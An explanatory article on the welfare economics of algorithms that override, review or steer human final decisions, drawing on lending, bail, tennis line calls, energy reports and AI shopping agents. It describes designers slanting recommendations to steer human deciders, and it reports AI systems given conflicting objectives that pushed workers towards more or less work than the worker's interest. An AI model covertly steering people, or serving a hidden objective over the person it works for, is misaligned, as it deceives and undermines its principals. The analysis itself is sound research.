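# Social welfare when an algorithm overrides or steers human final decisions

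## Who decides, who knows what, and how an algorithm can take control

Algorithms now influence many decisions that formally belong to a person, such as whether to grant a loan, release a defendant before trial, or open a child-protection investigation. Some of these systems only inform the person. Others replace or reverse the person's choice, or steer it with recommendations designed to produce the choice the system's makers want. Economists judge the welfare effects of such control by comparing how people fare with and without it. The result depends on whether the person deciding has information the algorithm lacks, whether that person is mistaken or has different aims, and how they react to the control.

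*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a lending company in Zhejiang province, China, handles credit applications from small-business owners. A machine-learning model assesses the risk from more than 20,000 variables, including records from the central bank's credit registry, and recommends approval or refusal, an amount, an interest rate and a term. The company then assigns the application at random to a loan officer, who talks with the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the final decision. Officers often depart from the model's recommendation. Across 18,490 loans from 2024, the model recommended on average 126,947 yuan at 18.15% interest for about 17 months, while the officers granted 161,846 yuan at 14.51% for about 25 months.

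The designer builds or commissions the algorithm and sets its objective. In Zhejiang, the designer is the company, which trained the model to maximise expected profit under a legal cap on interest. The decider formally makes the final decision, and here that is the loan officer. The affected person bears the outcome. Here that is chiefly the applicant, who needs the money and will carry the debt. One person can fill two of these roles. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes a robo-adviser that proposes trades when a portfolio drifts from its target. The investor who accepts or ignores the proposal is both decider and affected person.

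### Forms of control

Under plain advice, the designer truthfully reports the algorithm's estimate and the decider keeps the final say, meaning the power to determine which action takes effect. The Zhejiang lender has worked roughly like this since mid-2023.

Steering also leaves the final decision to the decider, but the designer chooses each recommendation for its effect on that decision and may depart from the honest estimate. Xu and Dean (2023), in *Decision-aid or Controller*, give the example of a loan manager who is unjustifiably lenient towards applicants of his own racial group. An algorithm that has learned this from his past decisions can report lower credit scores for that group to offset his leniency.

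With an override, the algorithm's choice takes effect in place of the decider's. Overrides can be limited to some cases, as in selective automation, where the algorithm decides some cases itself and leaves the rest to people. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) cites Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where reports of child maltreatment with a risk score above certain thresholds go forward automatically. A social worker has the final say on the remaining reports, using the score and other available information. A designer can also divide cases by how sure the algorithm is, and must then choose how much of the algorithm's estimate to show the people who handle the uncertain ones. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) treats dividing the cases and choosing what to show as a single design problem.

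In algorithmic review, the person decides first, and the algorithm may then block or reverse the decision. Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, place it between recommendation and full automation, and study it in professional tennis. From 2006, players at many tournaments could challenge an official's call and have the Hawk-Eye camera system reconstruct where the ball landed. If the reconstruction contradicted the call, the call was overturned in front of the whole stadium. If nobody challenged, the official's call stood even when it was wrong, so Hawk-Eye had the final say only when a player asked for review.

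The Zhejiang lender also tried full automation, which removes the human decision-maker. Its loan officers decided alone from 2016 to 2020, then its model did from 2021 to mid-2023. The company brought officers back after regulators capped its interest rate at 24%, which limited how much more the model could charge riskier borrowers, and after competition pushed it towards clients whose prospects are harder to judge from data. Tennis, by contrast, has moved towards full automation. *You still cannot be serious!*, from City St George's, a university in London, reports that Wimbledon's electronic line calling seemed to have no formal challenge system and no human override. About 80 former line judges stayed on as court assistants, with no power over the calls.

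These categories describe who formally has the final say, but practice can differ. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union, a credit score was formally advice to the lender but came close to fully automating the decision for applicants with low scores. A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions. But the German court that referred the case had found that a bank refuses the loan in almost all cases where the score is too low. The European court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it.

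### Probabilities and thresholds

Suppose that 85% of loan applicants repay. For someone who knows nothing else about an applicant, 85% is the prior, the probability a person holds before new evidence arrives. A signal is evidence that turns up more often in one state of the world than in another, as missed payments do among future defaulters. The posterior is the probability after taking the signal into account. If the algorithm's data lower this applicant's probability of repaying to 70%, that figure is the algorithm's posterior and the loan officer's starting point. Xu calls it the interim posterior because the officer may still adjust it after meeting the applicant and receiving a signal of their own.

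An algorithm's estimates are calibrated if they match the actual frequencies, so that among all applicants given a 70% chance of repaying, 70 in 100 repay. A calibrated algorithm can still be useless for telling applicants apart. If 85% of all applicants repay, an algorithm that gives every applicant an 85% chance is calibrated.

In the meeting, the officer asks about an odd gap in the firm's cash flow. Suppose that, among applicants with an estimate of 70%, a convincing explanation comes from 60% of those who will repay and from 20% of those who will default. Out of 100 such applicants, 70 will repay, and 42 of them explain the gap well. The other 30 will default, and 6 of them explain it well. That makes 48 good explanations, 42 of them from people who repay. Bayes' rule is the same count written in probabilities:

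P(repays | good explanation) = (0.70 × 0.60) / (0.70 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.20) = 0.42 / 0.48 = 87.5%

For an applicant who cannot explain the gap, the same arithmetic gives 28 out of 52, or about 54%. The 70% and the 87.5% are both calibrated, but they are based on different information, so a well-calibrated algorithm can still be a poor guide to the particular applicant the officer is reviewing.

Choosing between a safe and a risky action, such as jailing or releasing a defendant, depends on both the probability of a bad outcome and how bad each mistake would be. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, derive the cut-off for this choice. Let *a* be the loss from playing safe when the risk would have turned out well, and *b* the loss from taking the risk when it turns out badly. The risky action is better when the probability of a bad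 outcome is no higher than *a* / (*a* + *b*). If a default costs a lender four times as much as turning away a good customer, the cut-off is 1/5, so the lender's decision threshold is an 80% chance of repayment. The algorithm recommends refusal at 70%, while at 87.5% a loan is the better choice by the lender's own standard.

### Why decider and algorithm disagree

If the officer approves this applicant, the company's records will show a recommendation to refuse and a loan granted. At least three explanations fit those records.

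The officer may have private information, meaning knowledge about the case that the algorithm lacks. This is so in the calculation above, where the explanation is real evidence and the true chance of repayment is 87.5%.

Or the officer's prediction may be wrong. Suppose that 48 in 100 future defaulters give smooth explanations, the same share as among people who repay. The officer is just as confident after the meeting, but the true probability is still 70%. The algorithm can also be wrong. Tian Lu, who ran a field experiment on loan evaluations, told ASU News in *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that the gains from human judgement there came from a small set of cases in which the algorithm was wrong. Evaluators were more likely to disagree with the algorithm when the reasons behind its recommendation looked inconsistent, and those disagreements were much more likely to improve the decision.

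The third possibility is a preference gap, where the decider and the designer would choose differently even if both knew the same facts. The officer may accept the 70% estimate and still approve the loan, since she is content to lend at 65%, perhaps because she is behind her colleagues on approvals or comes from the applicant's home town. Xu calls the range between the two parties' thresholds the disagreement interval. Here it runs from 65% to 80%, and within it the officer and the company choose differently although they hold the same beliefs.

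Repayment data only partly distinguish these explanations. Across many such loans, a repayment rate near 87.5% would suggest private information, while a rate near 70% would fit a mistaken officer and a biased one equally well. When officers refuse applicants whom the algorithm would have accepted, there is no repayment to observe. Almog and colleagues point to the same gap in pretrial release, where nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have returned to court. They chose tennis partly because the ball's landing point is recorded whatever the official calls, and because an official has little private information that could justify a different call.

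Two lending studies show how hard it is in practice to separate officers' private information from error and bias. Chen and colleagues estimated how much each officer's decision raised or lowered profit compared with the model's terms. Officers added more where their notes recorded things like family support or an explanation for a lawsuit, which looks like private information. They added less at peak hours, which the study attributes to fatigue, and less where officer and borrower shared a home town, which it attributes to favouritism. Fisman, Paravisini and Vig (2016), in *Cultural Proximity and Loan Outcomes*, found that borrowers at an Indian bank got more credit when they shared a religion or caste with the officer. These borrowers also repaid better, even after the officer had moved on. Fisman and colleagues think the explanation that fits best is that a shared background helps an officer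 judge the borrower. The causal evidence is stronger in the Indian study because the bank's rotation of officers produced the matches, whereas Chen and colleagues had to assume that borrowers would have defaulted just as often on the model's terms. Both studies may well be right about their own lender, so a designer who knows only that officers favour their own group can't yet tell whether anything needs correcting.

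### The question Xu and Dean left open

Xu and Dean studied how far a designer can control final decisions through recommendations alone. Their model assumes that the algorithm has all the information the decider has, which they conceded some readers would find unpalatable. Because the decider has no private information, every disagreement comes from a mistake or a difference in preferences. Among the questions they listed as unaddressed was how social welfare, meaning how everyone concerned fares and not only the designer, changes when an algorithm tries to control the final decision. They expected the effect to depend on the decider's response and private information.

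The loan example shows how much can depend on the private information. Suppose the company gains 1 from each repaid loan and loses 4 from each default. Among the 48 applicants who explained the gap well, if the explanation is real evidence, 42 repay and 6 default, so lending to them earns 42 − 24 = 18. If it is noise, on average 33.6 repay and 14.4 default, so lending loses 24. An algorithm that forces a refusal therefore costs the company 18 in the first case and saves it 24 in the second, though the data are identical in both. Neither figure includes what the loans were worth to the applicants.

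The decider's response also matters, and every model has to make an assumption about it. Xu and Dean considered an officer who is unaware of the steering and one who reacts to it strategically. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) model people who treat a recommendation as independent of their own information although both draw on shared evidence. For example, a loan officer might read a credit report, see an algorithm's estimate based on the same report, and count the bad news twice. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua focuses on attention, since a better algorithm gives people less reason to make an effort.

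| Response assumption | What the decider does | Studied by |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware | Applies a fixed rule and does not notice that the designer slants the recommendations | Xu and Dean |
| Strategic | Knows what the designer is after and interprets each recommendation in that light | Xu and Dean |
| Over-compliant | Treats the recommendation as a default and finds it costly to be wrong after departing from it | McLaughlin and Spiess |
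| Double-counting | Treats the recommendation as fresh evidence although it overlaps with what the decider already knows | Amin and colleagues |
| Effort-reducing | Gathers or examines less evidence when an algorithm's prediction is at hand | Dell'Acqua; Agarwal and colleagues |
| Anticipating reversal | Changes the initial decision because the algorithm may overturn it | Almog and colleagues |

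## Whose welfare is counted, and why accuracy is not enough

The gain of 18 and the loss of 24 in the loan example count only the company's money. A business owner who gets a loan may keep a shop open with it, and one who defaults may ruin a relative who guaranteed the debt. To judge social welfare, an economist has to add these people in. One way to write the total is

W = Σ wᵢuᵢ + D − K

Here uᵢ is what person i gains or loses from the decision. The sum covers the affected persons and all third parties, including the guarantor and the lender's owners. The weight wᵢ sets how much a unit of gain to that person counts. D is the decider's benefit from the arrangement minus its burdens on them, such as effort or worry. K is the cost of building and running the system. An override or a slanted recommendation improves social welfare if it raises W.

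With equal weights, the sum does not depend on who gains and who loses. In Zhejiang, the officers' interest rates were on average 3.64 percentage points below the model's, a difference of 3,640 yuan on 100,000 yuan outstanding for a year. If the borrower would have taken the loan and repaid it at either rate, the lower rate moves that money from lender to borrower and leaves W unchanged. *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (Ning, 2026) applies the same accounting to purchases. Payments cancel out of the total, which leaves the value of the service, the resources used to provide it and the cost of choosing.

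Measuring D requires deciding which satisfactions to count. An officer who favours applicants from his home town presumably enjoys doing so, but few people would let his enjoyment offset the harm to everyone else. K is easy to understate because some costs fall on people whose time nobody bills. A half-hour conversation with a loan officer also takes half an hour of the applicant's time, and undoing a decision that people have already acted on can cost more than getting it right at the start.

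### Accuracy and the cost of errors

Accuracy, the share of cases decided correctly, leaves out most of this. Suppose two systems each assess 100 defendants before trial. A miss means releasing someone who goes on to commit a crime, and a false alarm means jailing someone who would not have.

| | Misses | False alarms | Accuracy | Loss if a miss costs 3 and a false alarm 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
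| System A | 8 | 2 | 90% | 8 × 3 + 2 = 26 |
| System B | 2 | 10 | 88% | 2 × 3 + 10 = 16 |

A is more accurate but does more harm. It would do less harm than B only if a miss were less than 1⅓ times as harmful as a false alarm, the point at which 8*m* + 2 equals 2*m* + 10. Running costs could also change the ranking. B's advantage is 10 units per 100 cases, so it disappears if B costs over 0.1 units more per case to run than A.

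The two systems might use the same risk estimates. If those estimates are calibrated, a cut-off of 50% gives the highest accuracy, because accuracy treats both errors as equally bad. If a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, the formula from McLaughlin and Spiess gives a cut-off of 1/(1 + 3), or 25%. The system with the lower cut-off jails more people, so it has fewer misses and more false alarms.

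Different people bear the two kinds of error. Moving from A to B reduces crime victims' losses by 18 units but increases defendants' losses by 8, because eight more of them are jailed needlessly. The net gain of 10 is a reason to prefer B only for someone willing to accept the added harm to defendants in exchange for the benefit to victims.

### Society's loss and the decider's loss

Someone has to supply the figure of three, and economists often infer such values from behaviour. A judge who jails everyone above a 25% risk and releases everyone else acts as if a miss were three times as bad as a false alarm. The inference is sound only if the judge weighs the same losses as society does.

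McLaughlin and Spiess compare society's loss with the judge's. Society loses when a released defendant commits a crime. The judge may lose more if the algorithm had recommended jail, because colleagues, the press or an audit may blame whoever ignored the warning. Suppose the blame adds 2 units to the judge's loss. After a recommendation to jail, the judge's cut-off falls from 25% to 1/(1 + 3 + 2), about 17%. An economist who watched only these cases would conclude that a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm. A designer who used that ratio in the next algorithm would be including the judge's fear of blame.

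For a defendant with a 20% risk, release has an expected social loss of 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 and jail has one of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so release is better. The judge, who also counts the blame for a bad release, sees a loss of 0.2 × 5 = 1.0 from release and sends him to jail. The blame is a real cost to the judge, but including it in D would make jail the socially better choice, and the defendant would lose his liberty to protect the judge's reputation. McLaughlin and Spiess leave the blame out of the social loss, which seems better for judging the individual case, particularly as courts can change how they treat judges who depart from a recommendation.

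### Choices about one's own life

The judge's private information is about another person's behaviour, and if the defendant goes free, later records can show whether it was accurate. When a decision affects the person making it, their private information includes their own tastes. A diner choosing between a burger and a salad knows how much they would enjoy each, and no later record will show which choice was right.

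Tastes matter less when one option is better for everyone. If two investment funds hold the same shares and one charges lower fees, the cheaper fund leaves any investor with more money. A chatbot therefore benefits people if it steers them towards that fund and harms them if it promotes the more expensive one. Such advice could reach many people. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) cite a survey of 836 UK retail investors in which 43% said they would use AI when deciding where to invest. But few consumer choices are as clear-cut as the one between these two funds.

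Some tastes are also more predictable than they seem. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, showed pairs of life stories to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and to a broadly representative sample of Americans, and asked which life each would prefer. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did, so the model has picked up much of what people commonly want. But another person's choice is a low standard for a system that would overrule people about their own lives, and how the person differs from others matters most in an override.

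People also misjudge their own interests. Sunstein's *Brave new world?* uses the economists' term "internalities" for the harm people do to their future selves. A diner who orders the burger every day may regret it at sixty, so we can't tell what is good for them from their order alone.

Suppose an app replaces a user's burger with a salad, and its designer calls the salad the correct choice. Whether the switch makes the user better off depends on what welfare is.

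On a preference-satisfaction account, a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. Many versions count only what the person would want if well informed. If the diner would have chosen the salad after learning the facts about their heart, the override makes them better off even if they complain. If they would still want the burger, the salad was not the correct choice for them, however healthy it is. Some people also want to make their own choices, and the override frustrates that wish whichever meal they get.

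On an experience-based account, a person's welfare depends on how their life feels to them. The salad is better for the diner if later years of good health feel good enough to outweigh a dull lunch and the irritation of being overruled. If the diner never notices the switch, only the dull lunch counts against the salad.

According to an objective-list account, some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Health is usually on the list, which favours the salad. Autonomy is often on it too, in which case the override makes the diner worse off in one respect, even if they never find out and would not have minded.

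These accounts can lead to different judgements of the same policy. *Chain Restaurant Calorie Posting Laws, Obesity, and Consumer Welfare* (Courtemanche, Frisvold and colleagues, 2020) studied laws that made chain restaurants display calories. Average body-mass index fell by 0.2, equivalent to about 1.5 pounds, but reported life satisfaction also fell. The laws would therefore count as an improvement if welfare were measured by weight, but not if it were measured by life satisfaction. Even the health gain is doubtful, because both effects were concentrated among people of healthy weight. The pattern fits a model in which the labels inform people and also make them feel bad about what they eat.

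### Putting a price on being steered

If choices can mislead and accounts of welfare differ, economists need another way to measure how steering affects people. They can ask people who have experienced it what they would pay to have it continue or stop. Allcott and Kessler (2019), in *The Welfare Effects of Nudges*, did this for home energy reports, one-page letters that compare a household's energy use with its neighbours' and suggest ways to save. The reports are a mild form of steering because they change what people know and how they feel about their energy use, without changing prices or forbidding anything.

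The study took place at Central Hudson, a gas and electricity utility in New York State. Opower, the software company that produced the reports, randomly assigned 19,929 households either to receive them or to a comparison group. About 9,960 households received up to four reports during the winter of 2014–15. The last report came with a survey offering choices between money and another year of reports. A household might choose between a $10 cheque alone and a $9 cheque with four more reports, and anyone who took the second option valued the reports at $1 or more. The survey also allowed negative values, for people who would pay not to receive the reports. The utility then sent cheques and reports according to what people chose.

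Allcott and Kessler's 2016 draft gives the formula that turns these answers into a welfare effect, averaged over households:

ΔW = ΔV − C + (π − φ)Δe

ΔV is the gain to the household, measured by its willingness to pay, and C is the cost of producing and sending the reports. Δe is the change in gas use, which is negative if the reports work. The utility earns a markup of π on each unit of gas, and burning that unit does φ of harm to others, mainly through pollution. Saving gas therefore helps society through this last term only if the harm exceeds the lost markup.

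Two programmes can save the same amount of gas and differ widely in ΔV. A household that learns its thermostat is badly set saves money with little sacrifice. A household that sits in the cold out of guilt may save just as much gas but be worse off. Conventional evaluations compare the value of the energy saved with the programme's cost, so they would rate the two cases equally.

According to *The Welfare Effects of Behavioral Energy Conservation in the United States*, a summary by the research centre J-PAL, households were willing to pay about $2.80 on average for a second year of energy reports. One in five would have paid at least $9, while 34% preferred not to receive the reports even for free. Average willingness to pay was $0.69 lower among people randomly given a version of the survey that reminded them of the comparison with their neighbours. Heavy users of energy were more likely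 to say the reports made them feel pressured or guilty.

The reports raised social welfare by a net $0.77 per household. Households bore about $2.10 in money, time, discomfort and psychological costs to save energy. Ignoring those costs would have put the gain at $2.87, which is 3.7 times the net figure. Across all programmes of this kind running by January 2017, the overstatement could have reached $620 million. Allcott and Kessler also built an algorithm to predict which households would benefit most, and found that targeting the reports at them would double the welfare gain.

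The method works well here because people had lived with the reports for a year before they put a dollar value on them. It still treats welfare as preference satisfaction and counts a dollar from a rich household the same as a dollar from a poor one. It is also hard to apply to covert steering. A loan officer who doesn't know that the designer has changed the credit scores cannot say what the change is worth to them, and telling the officer might end the effect the economist wants to measure.

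### Choices delegated to AI

*The Welfare Impact of Large Language Models* (Delaprez and Hortaçsu, 2026) compares people's purchases in a major restaurant market with choices generated by a language model, around the time that calorie labels became compulsory. The labels had little effect on what people ate, but delegating the choice to ChatGPT would cut total calories by up to 18%.

Like gas savings, a fall in calories is a change in behaviour that may or may not make diners better off. Delaprez and Hortaçsu therefore estimate a model of how customers and restaurants respond. In the model, total welfare rises, people who delegate gain substantially, and firms' profits go up. But dishes that the AI doesn't order disappear from menus and the market becomes more concentrated, which leaves people who still choose for themselves slightly worse off. A study that surveyed only ChatGPT's users would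 miss this loss to third parties. These effects come from simulating a market in which people delegate, so they depend on how well the model captures what diners want.

Prices, like menus, can change in response to an algorithm. In the theoretical model of *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026), an AI agent helps shoppers reach more products and choose without being distracted by whatever is most prominent. If the prices of both products on the platform fall, every consumer is at least as well off as before. If prices respond less favourably, consumers as a group can end up worse off even though they choose better.

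Ning found a similar conflict in a simulation, where the more accurate setup could leave consumers worse off. Two sellers offered subscriptions, each choosing one of three markups and one of three ways to describe the fees, which varied in clarity. A language model bought on the consumer's behalf. It picked the best offer 84.00% of the time with a calculator and 68.57% of the time when it instead received a verified total price for each offer. If every combination of seller strategies was equally likely, consumers did better with the calculator. Ning then let the sellers respond, considering only patterns of behaviour from which neither seller could profitably depart. In the worst such pattern for consumers, their surplus was 32.92 with the calculator and 53.06 with the verified totals.

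Part of the explanation may be that a buyer can be right more often and still make its few mistakes on the offers where sellers earn most. The reversal is not certain. When the sellers' strategies were held fixed and tested on new scenarios, the verified totals kept a lead of 25.51, with an interval from 10.69 to 42.08. But when Ning recalculated the strategies for resampled sets of scenarios, the range for the lead was −13.32 to 33.77, so the calculator could be ahead.

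Researchers writing in ProMarket gave 265 people 15 euros each to buy an item of clothing on Amazon. Those who took advice from conversational AI tended to spend more, without getting better products.

Delegation also weakens the link between choice and welfare that economists rely on elsewhere. A worker who picks her own hours stops when another hour's pay is no longer worth the effort, so a small change in her hours makes almost no difference to her welfare. If an app sets her hours and pushes her past that point, a small cut would benefit her. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *Welfare-Opaque Income*, prove that two economies can have identical incomes and identical responses to a tax, yet the tax can affect welfare differently in each because the apps follow different hidden rules.

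They also gave five AI systems choices between working arrangements, each with a stated score, in 4,500 runs. When told to serve the worker faithfully, the systems picked the highest-scoring option in essentially every run. When given conflicting objectives, Claude still mostly picked that option, while GLM usually moved towards less work and GPT-mini towards more. Someone who sees only the hours worked cannot tell which of these systems set them.

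### Choosing among distributions of welfare

An algorithm that steers decisions about many people distributes gains and losses among them. Doval and Smolin (2025), in *The welfare impact of recommendation algorithms*, work out which distributions a designer can achieve through information alone. In their model, a third party makes the final decision based on what it believes about each person. The algorithm sends a signal about the person, and the third party, knowing how the algorithm works, updates its belief by Bayes' rule. Each algorithm produces a welfare profile, a list of how well each type of person fares on average. The Bayes welfare set is the set of all profiles that some algorithm could produce.

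Their example is an online marketplace where half the sellers offer high quality and half offer low quality. A seller's earnings depend on how likely buyers think it is that the seller offers high quality. The seller earns 0 if that probability is below 1/3, 1 if it is at least 2/3, and 1/2 if it is in between. If the platform discloses every seller's quality, low-quality sellers earn 0 and high-quality sellers earn 1. If it discloses nothing, buyers put the probability at 1/2 for every seller, so every seller earns 1/2.

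A designer can improve on both full disclosure and no disclosure. Suppose the platform recommends every high-quality seller and a random half of the low-quality ones. Out of 100 sellers, it recommends 50 high-quality and 25 low-quality ones, so a recommended seller is high-quality with probability 2/3 and earns 1. High-quality sellers therefore earn 1, and low-quality sellers earn 1/2 on average. No seller does worse than under either of the other policies. Giving all sellers the same profit requires disclosing nothing, so equality in this market means giving up profit that some sellers could have earned without reducing the profit of others.

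From there, the designer can raise low-quality sellers' average profit to as much as 2/3, but only by reducing high-quality sellers' average profit to 5/6. The two averages add up to 3/2 under both schemes, so an equally weighted sum doesn't favor either one, and the designer has to decide which sellers matter more. The profile does not include buyers, although a third of the sellers recommended to them in the first scheme are low-quality.

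To find the whole set, Doval and Smolin use the formula

w_Π(θ) = E[ (μ(θ) / μ₀(θ)) × w(μ, θ) ]

The left side is the average welfare of type θ under algorithm Π. On the right, μ₀(θ) is that type's share of the population, μ(θ) is the probability that the third party assigns to the type after a signal, and w(μ, θ) is the resulting welfare. The ratio corrects for the fact that good sellers receive favourable signals more often than poor ones. A designer can combine any beliefs that average back to the population shares. Averaging the corrected payoffs with the same weights gives every attainable welfare profile.

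That condition on beliefs limits steering but not overrides. A platform that placed the orders itself could give every seller a profit of 1, which no recommendation could achieve, but buyers would be worse off.

In Doval and Smolin's second example, the choice of algorithm affects only the distribution of wages. Workers belong to group A or group B, half of each group is able, and employers pay a wage equal to the probability that a worker is able. If the algorithm can use data on ability alone, both groups earn 1/2 on average. If it can also use group membership, it can identify the able workers in A and the less able workers in B, and give everyone else the same signal. Able A workers then earn 1 and less able B workers earn 0. The remaining workers earn 1/2, because less able A workers and able B workers are present in equal numbers. Group A averages 3/4 and group B 1/4, and swapping the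 labels would reverse the result. The average across both groups is 1/2 under every algorithm, so W with equal weights is also the same.

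## When the human's private information outweighs the algorithm's correction

An override removes the decider's mistakes and biases, but it also discards whatever the decider knows that the algorithm does not. Xu and Dean's model left out this private information. In a 2024 paper, Xu includes it and studies when a designer who could decide a case alone should still leave it to someone who knows more but wants something different.

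### Two signals and two thresholds

The model has two states of the world and two actions. In lending, the applicant will either repay or default, and the actions are approving and refusing the loan. The algorithm's signal is public, so the designer and the decider reach the same interim posterior. The designer then either overrides the decider by acting on that posterior or leaves the case to the decider. A decider who gets the case also receives a private signal, updates to a final posterior, and approves the loan if that posterior reaches the decider's own threshold. The designer never sees the private signal and cannot pay the decider to choose differently.

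The private signal is either good or bad, so only two final posteriors are possible. According to Xu's Proposition 1, leaving the decision to the human strictly helps the designer if and only if both thresholds lie between them:

posterior after a bad signal < both thresholds < posterior after a good signal

If both posteriors are on the same side of the decider's threshold, the decider does the same thing after either signal, and the designer could have done at least as well alone. If both are on the same side of the designer's threshold, the designer would take the same action whatever the private signal was, so the designer loses whenever the decider does something else. Private information therefore helps only if it changes what the decider does and the designer would have made the same change.

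The two posteriors must therefore be further apart than the two thresholds. The wider the preference gap, the more the human must know before it is worth leaving the case to them.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. A lender loses as much by refusing a good applicant as by approving a bad one, so its threshold is a 50% chance of repayment. Its officers interview applicants, and 80% of those who will repay make a good impression, while 80% of those who will default make a bad one. One officer shares the lender's threshold, but another is so worried about defaults that she approves only applicants with at least an 88% chance of repayment. If the lender overrides the officers, it approves everyone in the group, because both of the algorithm's estimates are above 50%.

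| Algorithm's estimate | After a good interview | After a bad interview | Correct out of 100: override | Correct: officer with 50% threshold | Correct: officer with 88% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 85.7% | 27.3% | 60 | 80 | 40 |
| 90% | 97.3% | 69.2% | 90 | 90 | 80 |

When the algorithm's estimate is 60%, the first officer follows the interview and gets 80 cases right. Forcing her to approve everyone would reduce that to 60. The cautious officer refuses everyone, because even a good interview raises the estimate only to 85.7%, which is below her threshold. She is right only about the 40 applicants who would have defaulted. Her interviews are as informative as her colleague's, but they never change her decisions. The human can add value only if her posteriors are far enough apart, but that does not guarantee she will. The cautious officer's posteriors are 58 points apart,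 while the two thresholds are only 38 points apart.

When applicants have a 90% chance of repaying, a bad interview lowers that chance only to 69.2%. The first officer therefore approves everyone, and the company gains nothing by asking her. The cautious officer refuses the 26 applicants who interview badly, although 18 of them would have repaid. Overriding these refusals adds a net 10 correct decisions, because it approves those 18 along with the 8 who would not repay.

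The same interview is very valuable when the algorithm's prediction is uncertain but has no value when the prediction is confident. This fits Agarwal and colleagues' finding that the best policy automates confident cases and leaves uncertain ones to people.

All these figures use the company's weighting of errors. A threshold of 88% implies that a default is 0.88/0.12, or about 7.3, times as bad as a lost good loan. Suppose society agreed with the cautious officer, perhaps because defaults ruin the relatives who guarantee the debts. With the algorithm at 60%, approving everyone would then cause 40 × 7.3, or about 293, units of harm, and refusing everyone would cause 60. The override that looked like a correction would cause most of the harm. Proposition 1 identifies the better arrangement for the designer, which is also better for society only if the designer's threshold is right.

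### Better information, worse decisions

Xu's Proposition 3 shows that a better-informed decider can make worse decisions. The cautious officer can again serve as an example, with the algorithm held at 90% while the quality of her interviews varies.

| How often the interview is right | Chance of repayment after a bad interview | What she does | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (useless) | 90.0% | Approves everyone | 90 |
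| 60% | 85.7% | Refuses after a bad interview | 60 |
| 80% | 69.2% | Refuses after a bad interview | 80 |
| 95% | 32.1% | Refuses after a bad interview | 95 |

If her interviews are useless, she ignores them and approves everyone, as the company would. If they are right 60% of the time, a bad interview is enough to push an applicant below her 88% threshold. She then refuses 42 people, 36 of whom would have repaid. Training that made her useless interviews slightly informative would therefore cut her correct decisions by a third. With these numbers, she does worse than an override whenever her interviews are right between about 55% and 90% of the time. Above 90%, a bad interview also puts the applicant below the company's threshold, so the company would want the same refusals.

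This reversal arises only when both parties would initially choose the action the designer is more willing to take, here approval, and the designer cannot take the case back. A company free to override would get 90, 90, 90 and 95 correct decisions in the four rows, so better interviews would never hurt it (Xu's Proposition 4).

### Requiring a human, or the most accurate algorithm

Xu proves that decisions can get worse, measured by the designer's payoff, when a human must make every final decision or when the algorithm must be as accurate as possible.

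Whenever the thresholds differ and the private signal is never conclusive, there is some interim posterior at which leaving the case to the human is strictly worse than acting directly, as at 90% with the cautious officer. Xu treats the human-oversight requirement in the EU's AI Act as a rule that leaves decisions to the human. The proposition shows that cases where this does worse exist, but not how common they are. An officer with a threshold of 70% also disagrees with the company, yet at an estimate of 60% she would still be right 80 times in 100, while an override would be right 60 times. A preference gap alone is therefore a weak argument for taking the decision away from the human.

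The result about accuracy is more surprising, since the designer can still override. Suppose 300 people apply, 210 of them will repay, and the cautious officer's interviews are right 80% of the time. Without an algorithm, she starts by giving every applicant a 70% chance of repaying. A good interview raises this to 90.3%, which is high enough for her to approve the applicant, and a bad one lowers it to 36.8%. She therefore follows her interviews and makes 240 correct decisions.

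The company now brings in an algorithm that sorts the same people into 100 with a 90% chance of repaying and 200 with a 60% chance. As the first table shows, the company does best to approve both groups, which is right 90 times in the first and 120 times in the second, so the total drops from 240 to 210. If a rule also required the company to let the officer decide, the total would drop to 160. The algorithm's estimates are calibrated and nobody misreads them. They still lower the total because an officer who starts at 60% refuses even after a good interview, so what she learned in it is not used.

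The company could do better by making the algorithm less informative. Suppose it moves 40 of the 100 highly rated applicants, picked at random, into the lower group. That group now has 240 members, of whom 156 will repay, so its calibrated estimate is 65%. A good interview raises this to 88.1%, just above the officer's threshold. She decides 192 of these cases correctly. The company approves the other 60 applicants and is right about 54, for a total of 246 correct decisions. Xu's Proposition 8 shows more generally that when the most informative algorithm is not the best, the best one usually matches its estimates in one direction (here, 90%) and withholds information in the other.

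This design requires the company to know the officer's preferences and the quality of her signal, and Xu assumes it knows both exactly. If her threshold were 89% instead of 88%, she would refuse all 240 people in the lower group, and the total would be 138. The model also assumes that she updates by Bayes' rule and that her interviews are equally reliable whatever the algorithm has reported. Xu doubts that real people update this way. The second assumption fails when the interview and the algorithm draw on the same evidence, as in the double-counting that Amin and colleagues study.

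### What bail judges add to an algorithm

Applying Proposition 1 requires separating what deciders know from what they want, which Xu leaves to future research. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) did part of this for bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. The judges receive a report with an algorithm's risk scores and its recommendation to release or detain. The law allows them to consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or an arrest for a new crime. The study covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. Judges overrode the algorithm in 12% of cases where it recommended release and 54% of cases where it recommended detention.

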